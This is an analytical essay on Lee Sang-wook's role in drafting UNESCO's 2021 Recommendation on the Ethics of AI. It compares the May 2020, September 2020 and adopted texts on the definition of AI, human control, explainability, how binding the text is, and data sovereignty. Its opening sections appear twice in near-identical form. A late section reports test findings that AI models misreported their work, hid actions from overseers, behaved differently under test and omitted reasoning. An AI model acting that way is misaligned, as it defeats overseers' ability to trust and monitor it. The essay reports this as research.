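# Lee Sang-wook's role in drafting UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

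## How the UNESCO text was drafted and what Lee's position was

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is a set of norms for governments that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021. It sets out values and principles for AI and recommends what states should do in fields such as education, culture, labour and health. A group of 24 specialists wrote the first draft in 2020, and UNESCO's member states negotiated the final text in 2021. The group elected one of its members, Lee Sang-wook, a philosopher at Hanyang University in Seoul, as its rapporteur. UNESCO's documents spell his name Sang Wook Yi.

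Lee trained as a philosopher of science and holds a joint appointment in artificial intelligence at Hanyang. A conference biography, *Sangwook Yi*, also lists the philosophy of technology and the social study of science among his fields, along with his presidency of the Korean Society for Philosophy of Science from 2021 to 2023. He was a visiting scholar in the United States in the 2008-2009 academic year, according to the Harvard-Yenching Institute's *YI Sang-wook*. Two other roles are more relevant to the Recommendation. Since 2003 he has taken part in Korea's official technology assessments, in which the government has specialists study a new technology's likely effects on society. Since 2018 he has sat on COMEST, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, a standing body of independent experts that advises UNESCO.

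### What a UNESCO recommendation is

UNESCO sets norms through conventions, recommendations and declarations. A convention is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it, while a recommendation needs no ratification. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), the working document that the experts received in April 2020, defines a recommendation as a text in which the General Conference, the assembly of all member states, formulates principles and norms and invites states to apply them through legislation or other steps consistent with their constitutions. States that have adopted a recommendation then report on what they have done to apply it, generally every four years.

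A declaration needs no ratification either. UNESCO uses declarations for broad statements of principle, such as the 2005 Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights, and they do not normally require the same regular reporting. A recommendation therefore falls between a declaration and a treaty. A state can ignore a recommendation without breaking a treaty, but it still has to report every few years, which gives governments a reason to care about the wording. The experts disagreed about how strong that wording should be, among other things.

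### From the preliminary study to adoption

The project began with COMEST, whose extended working group on AI completed a preliminary study in February 2019. The group observed that no global instrument yet covered all the fields that guide the development and use of AI. Lee had joined COMEST the year before, but the working group was a separate body, so his COMEST membership does not by itself make him an author of the study. The study served as the technical basis for the General Conference's discussion in November 2019, when the member states asked the Director-General to prepare a recommendation for their next session, two years later.

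The Director-General appointed the Ad Hoc Expert Group (AHEG) in March 2020. Burger (2020) reported in *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI* that its members were to serve for 24 months. UNESCO describes them as independent experts chosen for geographical balance. Lee specifies that four came from each of six regions, which gives the correct total of 24 and fits the six electoral groups into which UNESCO sorts its member states.

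The pandemic forced the group to meet online. UNESCO gave the experts a working document with three proposed "foundational values" (respect for human rights, leaving no one behind, and care for the environment), as well as fifteen principles from a UN roundtable and twelve from COMEST for them to consider. It also came with a provisional outline of the text and tables of possible policy actions. The experts split into working groups and met in a joint online discussion from 20 to 24 April. UNESCO had asked for a draft by the end of that month. The group finished a little late, and UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) is dated 15 May.

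A public consultation followed from late June to early August. The cover note to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists more than 800 responses to an online questionnaire, more than 500 participants in regional meetings and about 500 in workshops that partner organisations ran for citizens and other interested parties. Together they produced over 50,000 comments. The experts began to review this material in mid-August, met online from 31 August to 4 September, and finished on 7 September. That is more than 2,000 comments per expert in about three weeks. The experts are unlikely to have read them all one by one, so somebody, most likely UNESCO's secretariat, must have sorted and condensed them first.

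UNESCO calls the May text the "first version" and the September text the "first draft", but Lee calls the September text the final draft because the group's drafting ended with it.

UNESCO sent the September draft to its member states and asked for written comments by the end of the year. Forty-eight states and two observers replied, many proposing changes to the wording. The secretariat spent January and February 2021 working these into the text, so the document that governments took up in April already differed noticeably from the experts' draft.

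UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records the negotiations. The rapporteur of that meeting held a separate office from Lee's. About 300 participants from 102 member states met online from 26 to 30 April, along with observers who included the United States, then outside UNESCO. They agreed to discuss only substantive amendments of high importance to a country, but still covered a very small part of the text that week. The chair therefore called informal consultations in June, where delegates spent more than forty hours over twelve days working through over 300 amendments to paragraphs 26 to 134. At a second formal session, from 21 to 25 June, delegates approved most of the results paragraph by paragraph.

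In April, governments had put brackets around the paragraphs on harm and on proportionality to show that the wording was not yet agreed, but in June they accepted both as originally written. They rewrote the list of grounds on which AI must not discriminate. They also removed the word "rights" in several places, so that the text referred, for instance, to access to information rather than a right to it. They made smaller edits throughout the preamble, which the experts had opened with the "profound and dynamic impact" of AI. In UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021), the same sentence refers to "positive and negative impacts" and includes the environment among the things affected.

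The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021. UNESCO's web page on the process, *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, gives the date as 24 November, the last day of the session.

### Lee's office in the expert group

According to UNESCO's page, the group elected a bureau of six by online vote: Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, as chair; Constanza Gomez Mont, Irena Nesterova, Golestan (Sally) Radwan and Peter-Paul Verbeek as vice-chairs; and Lee as rapporteur.

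What Lee did as rapporteur is much less clear. In international meetings, a rapporteur is usually responsible for the record or report that a body sends to whoever appointed it. Lee may have done that here, but UNESCO assigned nothing to a rapporteur when it set out the group's tasks. It asked the experts to write and revise the text "collectively", and its own secretariat to help with the group's reports and to prepare, translate and distribute its official documents. In that passage, UNESCO gave the bureau only a say, with the chair, in the dates of the summer meeting. No available source describes Lee's duties, and the title alone is not evidence that he was the main drafter.

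Lee was not among the six members who coordinated the working groups in the spring of 2020, when the text took shape. They were Robert Kroplewski, Julie Owono Assevini, Radwan, Ruttkamp-Bloem, Verbeek and Yi Zeng, a different person whose name is easy to mistake for Lee's in UNESCO's lists. Half of the six also sat on the bureau. I would treat Lee's absence from this group as only weak evidence that he had less influence on the text, since a member can shape a text heavily without coordinating a group, and a coordinator may do little more than collect other people's paragraphs. But the office he held is not enough reason to credit him with a particular passage.

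## How the UNESCO text was drafted and what Lee's position was

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is a set of norms for governments that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021. It sets out values and principles for AI and what states should do in fields such as education, culture, labour and health. A group of 24 specialists wrote the first text in 2020, and UNESCO's member states negotiated the final one in 2021. The group elected one of its members, Lee Sang-wook, a philosopher at Hanyang University in Seoul, as its rapporteur. UNESCO's documents spell his name Sang Wook Yi.

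Lee works mainly in the philosophy of science and holds a joint appointment in artificial intelligence at Hanyang. A conference biography, *Sangwook Yi*, adds the philosophy of technology and the social study of science to his fields, and says he presided over the Korean Society for Philosophy of Science from 2021 to 2023. He was a visiting scholar at Harvard-Yenching from August 2008 to June 2009, according to the Harvard-Yenching Institute's *YI Sang-wook*. Two of his other roles are more relevant to the UNESCO text. Since 2003 he has taken part in Korea's official technology assessments, which study a new technology's likely effects on society. Since 2018 he has also sat on COMEST, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, a standing body of independent experts that advises UNESCO.

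### What a UNESCO recommendation is

UNESCO sets norms through conventions, recommendations and declarations. A recommendation needs no ratification, unlike a convention, which is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), the working document for the experts' first discussions, defines a recommendation as a text in which the General Conference, the assembly of all member states, formulates principles and norms and invites states to apply them through legislation or other steps in keeping with their own constitutions. States then report on what they have done, generally every four years.

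A declaration needs no ratification either. UNESCO uses declarations for broad statements of principle, such as the Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights of 2005, and they do not normally involve the same regular reporting. A recommendation therefore falls between a declaration and a treaty. A state that ignores a recommendation breaks no treaty, but UNESCO will keep asking each state what it has done, so governments have a reason to care about the wording. The experts disagreed about how strong that wording should be, among other things.

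### From the preliminary study to adoption

The project began with COMEST, whose extended working group on AI completed a preliminary study in February 2019. The group stressed that no global instrument yet covered all the fields that guide the development and use of AI. Lee had joined COMEST in 2018, but his membership alone does not mean he helped write the study. The study served as the technical basis for the General Conference's discussion in November 2019, when the member states asked the Director-General to prepare a recommendation for their next session in 2021.

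The Director-General appointed the Ad Hoc Expert Group (AHEG) in March 2020. Burger (2020) reported in *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI* that its members were to serve for 24 months. UNESCO describes them as independent experts chosen for geographical balance. Lee says four came from each of six regions, which matches the group's total of 24 and UNESCO's six electoral groups of member states.

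The group had to meet online because of the pandemic. It started from a working document in which UNESCO proposed three "foundational values" (respect for human rights, leaving no one behind, and care for the environment) and listed fifteen principles from a UN roundtable and twelve from COMEST. The annexes contained a provisional outline of the text and tables of possible policy actions. The experts split into working groups and held joint discussions from 20 to 24 April. UNESCO had wanted a draft by the end of that month, but its *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) is dated 15 May.

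A public consultation followed, from late June to early August. UNESCO counted more than 800 online responses, more than 500 participants in regional meetings and about 500 in workshops run by partner organisations, according to the cover note to its *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Together they produced over 50,000 comments. The experts began reviewing this material in mid-August, met online from 31 August to 4 September, and finished on 7 September. That is more than 2,000 comments per member in about three weeks, so it is unlikely that the experts read them all one by one. Someone, most likely UNESCO's secretariat, must have sorted and condensed them first.

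UNESCO calls the May text the "first version" and the September text the "first draft", but Lee calls the September text the final draft because the group's drafting ended with it.

UNESCO sent the September draft to its member states and asked for written comments by the end of the year. Forty-eight states and two observers replied. The secretariat spent January and February 2021 working their comments into the text, so the document that governments took up in April differed from the experts' draft.

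UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records the negotiations. That rapporteur served the governments' meeting, an office separate from Lee's. About 300 participants representing 102 member states met online from 26 to 30 April. The observers included the United States, which was not then a UNESCO member. Delegates agreed to discuss only substantive amendments of high importance to a country, but they still covered only a very small part of the text that week. In June, they worked through more than 300 amendments to paragraphs 26 to 134 in informal consultations that took twelve days and over forty hours. At a second formal session, from 21 to 25 June, they approved most of the results one paragraph at a time.

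In April, governments put brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed, around paragraphs on harm and on proportionality, but in June they accepted both in their original form. Elsewhere they removed wording that treated access to information, and being told about algorithmic processing, as rights. They also made smaller edits throughout the preamble. The experts had opened with the "profound and dynamic impact" of AI. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) has "positive and negative impacts" in the same sentence and adds the environment to the list of things affected.

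The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021, although UNESCO's web page on the process, *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, gives the date as 24 November, the last day of the session.

### Lee's office in the expert group

The group elected a bureau of six by online vote. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, became chair. Constanza Gomez Mont, Irena Nesterova, Golestan (Sally) Radwan and Peter-Paul Verbeek became vice-chairs, and Lee became rapporteur. UNESCO lists all six as bureau members.

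What he did as rapporteur is much less clear. In international meetings, a rapporteur is usually responsible for the record or report that a body sends to whoever appointed it. Lee may have done that here, but UNESCO assigned no tasks to a rapporteur when it set out the group's work. It asked the experts to write and revise the text "collectively", and it asked its own secretariat to help with the group's reports and to prepare, translate and distribute its official documents. In that passage, it gave the bureau only a say in the dates of the summer meeting. UNESCO's page on the process gives Lee's title but doesn't describe his duties. The title alone is therefore poor evidence that he led the drafting.

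Lee also did not run any of the working groups in the spring of 2020, when the text took shape. The six coordinators were Robert Kroplewski, Julie Owono Assevini, Radwan, Ruttkamp-Bloem, Verbeek and Yi Zeng, who is not Lee, despite the similar name in UNESCO's lists. Three of them also sat on the bureau. These roles are weak evidence of who influenced the text, since a member can shape it heavily in discussion and a coordinator may do little more than collect other people's paragraphs. Lee's position alone is not enough to credit him with a particular passage.

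### Inside the meetings

Lee himself is the main source on what the meetings were like. In a Korean guide to the Recommendation published by the Korean National Commission for UNESCO, he recalls that when the experts could not resolve a dispute, they postponed it by saying "Let's park this!" He also recalls that government observers submitted written comments, which the group considered the next day.

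The official record partly supports the second point. More than 40 observers from member states and international bodies attended the April discussions, and UNESCO confirms that they gave the experts written comments. Over 100 observers registered for the September meeting, from 43 member states, UN bodies and non-governmental organisations. Governments were pressing their views on the experts months before the formal negotiations opened, so a concession in the 2020 drafts may reflect a government's wishes as easily as an expert's.

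Lee also describes pressure from inside UNESCO. The communication and information sector, which deals with media and the internet, had its own demands. So did Gabriela Ramos, the Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences, who wanted the text to do more on gender and to offer policies that governments could act on. The experts were formally free to decide the text's content and structure, but UNESCO acknowledges that Ramos's department supported their work throughout. UNSCEB's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* records that Ramos also moderated a July 2020 meeting on a joint UN contribution to the group. UNESCO had led the drafting of that contribution, so it helped write some of the outside advice that its independent experts received.

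The September draft seems largely consistent with Lee's view. In it, the experts said they aimed at "practical realization" through concrete policy recommendations, with a strong emphasis on gender equality and the environment. They also cited the Internet Universality Indicators, a UNESCO tool for assessing a country's internet, which the organisation's communication programme had endorsed in 2019.

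None of this proves that Ramos or the communication sector changed the experts' minds. UNESCO's staff had made the same proposals before the experts began drafting. The April working document suggested making gender equality a principle in its own right, devoted a section to making principles actionable, and promoted the same internet indicators. Most likely, Ramos and the communication sector pushed in a direction UNESCO had already chosen, and Lee saw them do so in the meetings.

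These passages also stayed in the text. In 2021 Iran asked to delete the reference to the internet indicators, but other states refused. Russia objected to the term "gender diversity", and the others kept that too. They had earlier agreed to keep the emphasis on women and girls, partly because gender equality is one of UNESCO's two global priorities, according to UNESCO's record of the talks.

### How far to trust Lee's commentary

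Lee wrote the preface to his guide after the Recommendation was adopted, but the body treats the 2021 negotiations as still to come. He must therefore have largely written the body in the months after 7 September 2020, and he seems not to have revised it when the final text appeared. The guide is useful on the expert group's debates because they were still fresh when he wrote, but its early date seriously limits its use as an account of the adopted text. The "final draft" he explains had yet to be negotiated by 102 states, so each clause he discusses needs checking against the 2021 version. His later paper for the same commission, *유네스코 「인공지능 윤리 권고」 이행을 위한 한국의 ‘준비도 평가’* (Lee, 2024), discusses Korea's preparations for carrying out the Recommendation and starts from the adopted text.

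Lee's account is fairly accurate where it can be checked. It matches UNESCO's record on the number of experts and the written comments from observers, but he says the group had three weeks to produce its first version, while UNESCO says six. He may have counted from the end of the joint discussions on 24 April to the date on the text, 15 May, which is exactly three weeks. UNESCO's dates are the safer source for durations.

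UNESCO published what the experts agreed on but not who had argued for what, so comparing the May and September drafts can show that a sentence changed but not whose objection changed it. Lee is both a witness and a party to the disputes over human control, the definition of AI, data and harmony. He was explaining to Korean readers a text he had helped write, and he would naturally remember his own arguments best. Testimony from Ruttkamp-Bloem, Verbeek or Yi Zeng, who each coordinated a working group, would be the best test of his account. Comparing the drafts can show only whether the wording moved in the direction he says he wanted.

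## Human control, transparency and the definition of AI

In his Korean guide, Lee describes today's AI as "unfamiliar" (낯선). People are used to dealing with other people, who mean something by what they do, and with tools, which don't seem to mean anything. AI fits neither pattern because it produces output that looks intended even though, Lee holds, it has no intentions or awareness.

Lee's example is The Next Rembrandt, a portrait from 2016. A team used software to analyse Rembrandt's paintings and generate a new picture in his style, then printed it in layers to imitate brushwork. A viewer may ask why the painter gave the sitter that expression. In Lee's view, the software had no reason, because it had no intentions. The team did have reasons for choosing the artist and the material, so human intentions shaped the portrait even though nobody decided on each stroke. People can therefore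 be responsible for what a machine produces even if the machine has no intentions.

Lee infers that policy should address AI that exists or soon will, not the conscious machines of fiction. He had taken a similar position before UNESCO appointed the expert group, in *Artificial Intelligence and Existential Risk*, a Korean paper from January 2020. There he reviewed the debate about "existential" risk from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and concluded that "practical" risks deserve more attention while AI is being developed. Practical risks are harms that present or near-future systems cause or are likely to cause, for example by reproducing and spreading social prejudice.

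A system without intentions could still do enormous damage, so the argument also depends on a forecast that very powerful systems are far off, or a judgement that present harms should come first anyway.

The drafts moved towards the near term. In the May version, UNESCO's experts called for continuous research into the risks of "long-term AI" in order "to avoid catastrophic harms". In the same passage of the September draft, they asked only for research on the "potential safety and security risks of AI technologies", and member states kept that wording. The change is consistent with Lee's position, though it is not clear who asked for it.

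### What counts as AI

According to Lee, the experts also disagreed about how to define AI. The technical members wanted precision, while others wanted a text that policymakers could use. The group compromised by varying its terms and referring mostly to "AI systems" over their whole life cycle. A definition based on techniques goes out of date when techniques change, but a loose one may cover much of the ordinary software a government owns.

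In May, UNESCO's experts declined to give a single definition of AI because it would have to change with the technology. They described AI systems as technological systems that process information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", typically with aspects of learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. In September they added reasoning to the list but changed little else in the sentence. The word "resembles" let people agree that a system's behaviour looks intelligent without agreeing on whether it is intelligent. The word also fits Lee's idea of unfamiliar AI, but it was in the first version and could have come from anyone.

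UNESCO's experts made larger changes to the definition of the AI life cycle. The May version listed five stages (research, design, development, deployment and use) in paragraph after paragraph. In September the experts mostly replaced this list with "life cycle", which they extended to trade, financing, monitoring, validation and termination. They also widened the term "AI actors" from those who play an active role in the life cycle to anyone involved in at least one stage, including end-users, start-ups and universities. This probably matters more in practice than the wording on intelligence, because many of the duties in the text fall on AI actors. Under the September definition, an investor who finances a system is arguably an AI actor.

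The compromise left the definition of AI partly unclear. In both drafts, the experts wrote that AI systems contain models and algorithms that produce "a capacity to learn", but they also listed scheduling, search and optimization among the methods of AI. A program that draws up a hospital's staff rota from fixed rules does scheduling but does not learn, so a ministry could not tell from the definition whether it needs an ethical impact assessment, the procedure for identifying a system's ethical effects.

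The experts also listed cyber-physical systems, such as robots and the internet of things, as a method of AI alongside machine learning. This was a category mistake, since a robot may or may not use AI. The adopted text, revised after the expert group had finished, is a little more precise. It lists only machine learning and machine reasoning as examples of methods, and treats robots and connected devices as things in which people can use AI. Member states also dropped the experts' claim of "large international consensus" on the features of AI that the text addresses.

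### Whether AI could have a status of its own

Another dispute concerned human-centredness, the requirement that AI serve human dignity and rights. Stronger readings also require that people can always intervene in a system and understand its workings. Lee reports that a minority of technologists and philosophers wanted to leave open the possibility that AI could have some moral or institutional status. Something has moral status if how it is treated matters for its own sake, while institutional status could resemble the legal standing of companies. The lawyers objected strongly. Other members sympathised with the minority but feared that the idea would weaken the text.

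Lee does not say which side he took, and his view of AI as unfamiliar doesn't make it clear. Someone who thinks machines lack awareness has a reason to deny them moral status, but could consistently support an institutional status for AI, because companies have legal standing without being aware.

The minority won no concessions on the legal question. In May, UNESCO's experts asked governments not to delegate responsibility to an AI system or give it legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. The experts kept the ban on legal personality in September, and member states kept it in 2021. In all three texts, the ban appears beside the demand that a person or an existing legal entity always be accountable. That suggests why the sympathisers hesitated. Governments might take this demand less seriously if the same document suggested that an AI system could one day be accountable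 for its own actions.

The text did become less exclusively about people. In May the experts wanted AI to work for the good of "humanity, individuals, societies, and the environment". In September they added ecosystems to that aim and to many other passages, and mentioned animal welfare in the preamble. These changes widened what AI should serve without giving AI any standing. The experts also added "non-humans" to a warning about threats to the coexistence of humans and the natural environment. The word was ambiguous. They probably meant animals, but a machine is also non-human. The adopted text has "other living beings" instead, which excludes machines.

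The experts also revised a remark about how AI might affect people's understanding of themselves. In May they wrote that AI could in the long term challenge humans' "special sense of experience and consciousness", but added that "this is not yet the case". In September they changed "consciousness" to "agency", roughly the capacity to act on one's own account, and deleted the qualification. Member states kept the new wording.

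It is unclear who gained from this change. Removing the word "consciousness" would have suited the lawyers, because the sentence no longer suggests that machines might become aware. But agency is easier to attribute to a machine than consciousness is, so the minority had no obvious reason to object either.

Smaller edits went more clearly against the minority. In May the experts wanted accountability for the "decisions and behaviour" of AI systems. This became "outcomes and behaviour" in September and "outcomes and the functioning" in the adopted text. People might "share control" with AI in the May version, but only "rely on" it in the later ones. In the adopted text, UNESCO also asks states to raise awareness of anthropomorphization, or treating machines as if they were human, "including in the language used to mention them".

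The rules on human control became stricter too. All three texts allow people to cede control to AI in limited contexts for reasons of efficacy, provided that humans keep ultimate responsibility. In September, UNESCO's experts added that humans must have the final say in life-and-death decisions. Member states extended this requirement to decisions whose effects are irreversible or hard to reverse. They added that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI.

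### When a better system is harder to explain

Lee's argument about transparency begins with the purpose of automation, which is to let tasks run without constant human intervention. If a person had to follow and approve every step, there would be little reason to automate the task.

He describes deep learning, which trains networks with many layers on large amounts of data, as "translucent" (반투명), neither opaque nor fully explicable. Engineers know how they trained such a network and can inspect every number in it, but they usually can't use those numbers to give a doctor or patient a complete and usable reason for a particular output.

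The ethical argument is that a less explicable system may be the better choice if it is more effective, for example in medicine. Suppose one system finds 85 of every 100 tumours and can show a doctor what it relied on, while another finds 95 but can't. A hospital that insisted on the first would miss ten more tumours in every hundred. Doctors already prescribe some drugs that nobody fully understands because trials have shown that they work. Lee concludes that explainability is one value among several and that societies must decide when each should prevail. This is also part of the case for adaptive governance, meaning rules that countries can adjust to their circumstances.

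The most serious problem with this argument is that errors could go undetected. The figure of 95 comes from tests, and the system may have learned to recognise something about the scanners in the test hospital instead of the tumours. It would fail at another hospital. Without an explanation, the doctors there might not notice until many patients had come to harm, and those patients would struggle to show what went wrong or who was responsible. Explanation is partly how people find out whether a system is effective, so a society can't simply give up explanation in exchange for effectiveness.

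Lee could reply that hospitals can monitor results without understanding the mechanism, as they do with drugs. This is a good answer where results appear quickly and are easy to count. It is much weaker in hiring, where an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done. Medicine is therefore a favourable case for his argument, and I doubt the argument applies to courts or recruitment without much stronger safeguards.

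In the adopted text, UNESCO asks states to ensure that humans always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, with AI assisting them. This solves only part of the problem, because a doctor who disagrees with an unexplained result must still either defer to the system or overrule it. Always deferring would make her decision a formality, but always overruling the system would lose the extra accuracy the hospital chose it for.

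The experts were more open about such conflicts in 2020 than member states were in 2021:

| Conflict | May 2020 version | September 2020 draft | Adopted text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between values and principles generally | No general passage | "inevitable trade-offs" | "there may be tensions" |
| Between transparency and principles such as safety | "many trade-offs exist" | "some trade-offs exist" | "there may be a need to balance" |
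| Between accuracy and explainability | "there will be a trade-off" | A question to ask about each system | No explicit mention |

The last row is closest to Lee's medical example. In May, UNESCO's experts wrote that many algorithms were still not explainable, and that the trade-off would last until full explainability was possible "with minimal impact on functionality". In September, they instead told governments to consider an algorithm's explainability and its trade-offs with accuracy. Member states kept only the word "feasibility" from that passage.

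Member states also strengthened the demand for explanation. In the adopted text, UNESCO asks AI actors to "commit to ensuring that the algorithms developed are explainable". People should receive a meaningful explanation when a system affects them, unless the effect is temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low risk. They should also be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and to put their case to a member of staff who can correct the decision. Member states added the accountability objection almost directly, warning that a lack of transparency can prevent people from challenging decisions and may infringe their right to a fair trial and effective remedy.

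Lee's argument still has some support in the adopted text. The level of explanation should be "appropriate to the context and impact", and UNESCO asks that AI systems used in health be effective as well as safe. Missing a tumour is also a safety issue, and safety is one of the principles that states may balance against transparency. A health ministry could therefore defend the less explainable system, but it would have to justify the choice more carefully than under the May version.

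### Deception and monitoring since 2021

Lee also claimed in 2020-21 that AI cannot deceive and is essentially a calculator. Findings from 2025 and 2026 make this hard to defend as a description of how AI behaves. In tests, some models gave false accounts of their work, hid actions from their overseers, or behaved differently when they appeared to recognise a test. Researchers designed many of these tests to provoke such behaviour, so the results do not show how common it is in ordinary use. They also do not show that a model is aware of anything or intends to deceive as a person does, and Lee could keep his claim by defining deception to require awareness. But a system can mislead people whether or not it is aware, and a calculator does not behave differently when it is being tested. By the standard of Lee's own January 2020 paper, deception by present systems is now a practical risk.

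Research on monitoring also complicates his picture of translucent AI. Many recent models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, which the deep-learning systems of 2020 mostly did not do. Reading this reasoning helps overseers catch misconduct, but researchers have found that models sometimes leave out considerations that influenced their answers. By late 2026, newer models could also solve harder problems without visible reasoning and had more control over what their written reasoning revealed. A hospital that chose a less explicable system on Lee's grounds would therefore need to check the system against patient outcomes, since its account of its own reasoning could be incomplete or false.

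## How binding the text should be, and the disputes over data sovereignty and harmony

Lee's view that societies should decide how much explanation to demand from AI was part of a larger dispute over how firmly UNESCO should tell governments what to do. According to his Korean guide, many African states wanted "must" where the text had "should", while Britain and some in industry wanted a minimal text. The experts served as individuals, so they must have heard these positions through observers' comments, the regional consultations, or members who shared the view common in their region.

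The recommendation would not bind states as a treaty does, whichever verb it used. The choice still mattered because officials borrow from such texts when they draft laws, and campaigners quote them against governments. A government that has accepted "must" will find it harder to call a safeguard optional.

### Hard and soft regulation

Hard regulation means laws with penalties. Soft regulation means codes of conduct, certification and other norms that people follow without a legal threat.

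The case for firm rules is clearest for a country that imports nearly all its AI. It has little leverage over a company abroad, which can ignore a voluntary code whenever doing so is profitable. A law imposes the same duty on every company, however careful, and lets people who are harmed go to court. In the September draft, UNESCO's experts warned that poorer countries were "more exposed and vulnerable to exploitation by large technology companies" because they lacked infrastructure, skilled people and regulations.

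Supporters of a minimal text could answer that detailed duties go out of date, burden small firms and duplicate existing law. Britain stayed close to this position in 2021. Britain and Singapore asked UNESCO to record that they would have preferred the privacy wording in the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a new formula.

Lee favours soft regulation, partly because nobody knows how the technology will develop. A law written around today's systems may forbid something harmless and miss something dangerous, and legislatures are slow to correct their mistakes. He also thinks norms work better when people adopt them willingly. An engineer who sees testing for bias as part of good engineering will do it even where no inspector would look, rather than doing only what is needed to avoid a fine.

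He supports this by comparing how Americans and Europeans handle research misconduct. Since 2000, United States federal policy has defined misconduct as fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and agencies can bar offenders from funding. European academies have put more weight on codes that describe good research practice in general. These codes can cover bad habits that fall short of fraud, such as careless record-keeping or giving authorship to someone who did no work.

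The comparison has limits. Researchers publish their methods for colleagues to criticise, and a bad reputation can end a career, whereas an AI company may keep its data and methods secret. Parts of Europe have also moved towards legal rules. In 2020 Sweden made a national board responsible for investigating serious misconduct, which universities had previously investigated themselves. This followed the scandal over Paolo Macchiarini, a surgeon whose own institute had at first cleared him.

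Lee's point about uncertainty is stronger, but it is mainly an argument against detailed technical rules. A legislature can require a company to test a system before release, or to name a person responsible for it, without knowing what the system will look like in ten years.

The experts settled on adaptive governance, under which each country chooses its own mix of binding and non-binding rules and adjusts it as the technology changes. Lee recalls that some members agreed only on condition that the minutes recorded their dissent. As rapporteur, he was well placed to know, but the published drafts don't show who dissented or whether they wanted firmer or looser rules.

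The compromise seems to date from the spring, at least in outline. The May version already included the principle of "multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance", under which UNESCO's experts described a range from self-regulation and certification to national laws and, "where possible and necessary", international instruments. In September they kept the principle's name but removed the range from it, and mentioned soft governance only later in the draft, in a passage on certifying AI systems. The bargain Lee describes is therefore clearer in the May version than in the September draft he was explaining.

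### Where "should" became "must"

Lee also says that some instances of "should" became "must". He is right about the September draft, but governments reversed several of the changes when they negotiated UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) the following June. Russia, China and others raised further amendments at the General Conference that November, according to 総務省's *UNESCOのAI倫理勧告* (2022), a set of slides from Japan's communications ministry, but the conference adopted the text without substantive change. The last column of the table therefore covers both the June text and the adopted one.

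| Duty | May 2020 version | September 2020 draft | June 2021 and adopted text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respect human rights | should | must | must |
| Respect privacy | should | must | must |
| Follow environmental law | should | must | must |
| Make a person or legal entity responsible | should | must | should |
| Respond to changes in technology | should | must | should |
| Act on the Recommendation's own principles | should | must | should |
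| Respect sovereignty in the use of data | not mentioned | should | must |

Governments mostly kept "must" where international or domestic law already bound them, as with human rights, and went back to "should" where the experts had tried to create a new duty through the Recommendation itself. There are exceptions. In 2021 governments wrote that the precautionary principle "must be favoured" when nobody can show that an AI application will work as intended or that its safeguards justify it, and that the data pupils provide while learning with AI "must not" be open to misuse.

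Governments made two other changes in 2021 that probably mattered more than any of these verbs. They inserted "on a voluntary basis" into the sentence that recommends the text to member states, and they removed a paragraph on international law. In May the experts had asked states to "consider" an international legal framework on AI, and in September to "develop and implement" one, but the June text has no such request.

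Yet the Recommendation's voluntary status also protected some of its wording. Russia and Iran wanted to make the passage on open data subject to domestic legislation. UNESCO records that a large majority refused, partly because the Recommendation was non-binding and everyone understood that national laws would stand. Delegates had also agreed earlier not to weaken the text. Lee could have used this to argue for his side that governments will accept more demanding language when no court can hold them to it, though such language can't then be enforced.

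Governments also put their dissents on the public record. Japan accepted the ban on legal personality for AI but said that states should not rule out discussing it. Singapore put on record that a general call to share code or datasets, without specifying with whom, could endanger privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity. Such notes let a state object without blocking agreement, and they show later readers where the consensus was weak. The experts' minuted dissents could have done the same if UNESCO had published them with the drafts.

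### Data sovereignty

Data sovereignty is the claim that a state has authority over data generated by its people or on its territory. In the clearest intervention he reports making in the group's debates, Lee argued that authoritarian governments could misuse the concept. Such a government could, for instance, order companies to keep all messages on local servers, where the police can read them, and present the order as a defence of the nation's data.

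Lee reports that most members saw the danger but kept data sovereignty as a defence for countries whose data others exploit. For example, a foreign company might gather crop data from a country's farmers, train a system on it and sell forecasts back to them. A state with no authority over the data can't set terms for the company or insist that local researchers get access. But a government with the power to make a foreign company negotiate over crop data can also use that power to demand the company's files on dissidents.

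The limits on the power therefore matter more than its name. Data sovereignty was not in the May version, so the exchange Lee describes most likely took place during the revision in August and September. In the September draft, UNESCO's experts defined it as states regulating data "generated within or passing through their territories", in compliance with international law and with respect for privacy and other human rights. As written, these conditions meet Lee's objection. He may have prompted them, but so may any other member who saw the danger. The words "passing through" make the power very broad, since a message between two countries may cross a third.

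In 2021 governments deleted the term "data sovereignty" from both paragraphs where the experts had used it. But they kept nearly all of the definition and strengthened the sentence before it, so that "national sovereignty must be respected in the use of data". States "can regulate" the same data as before, on much the same conditions, so authoritarian governments kept that authority despite Lee's warning.

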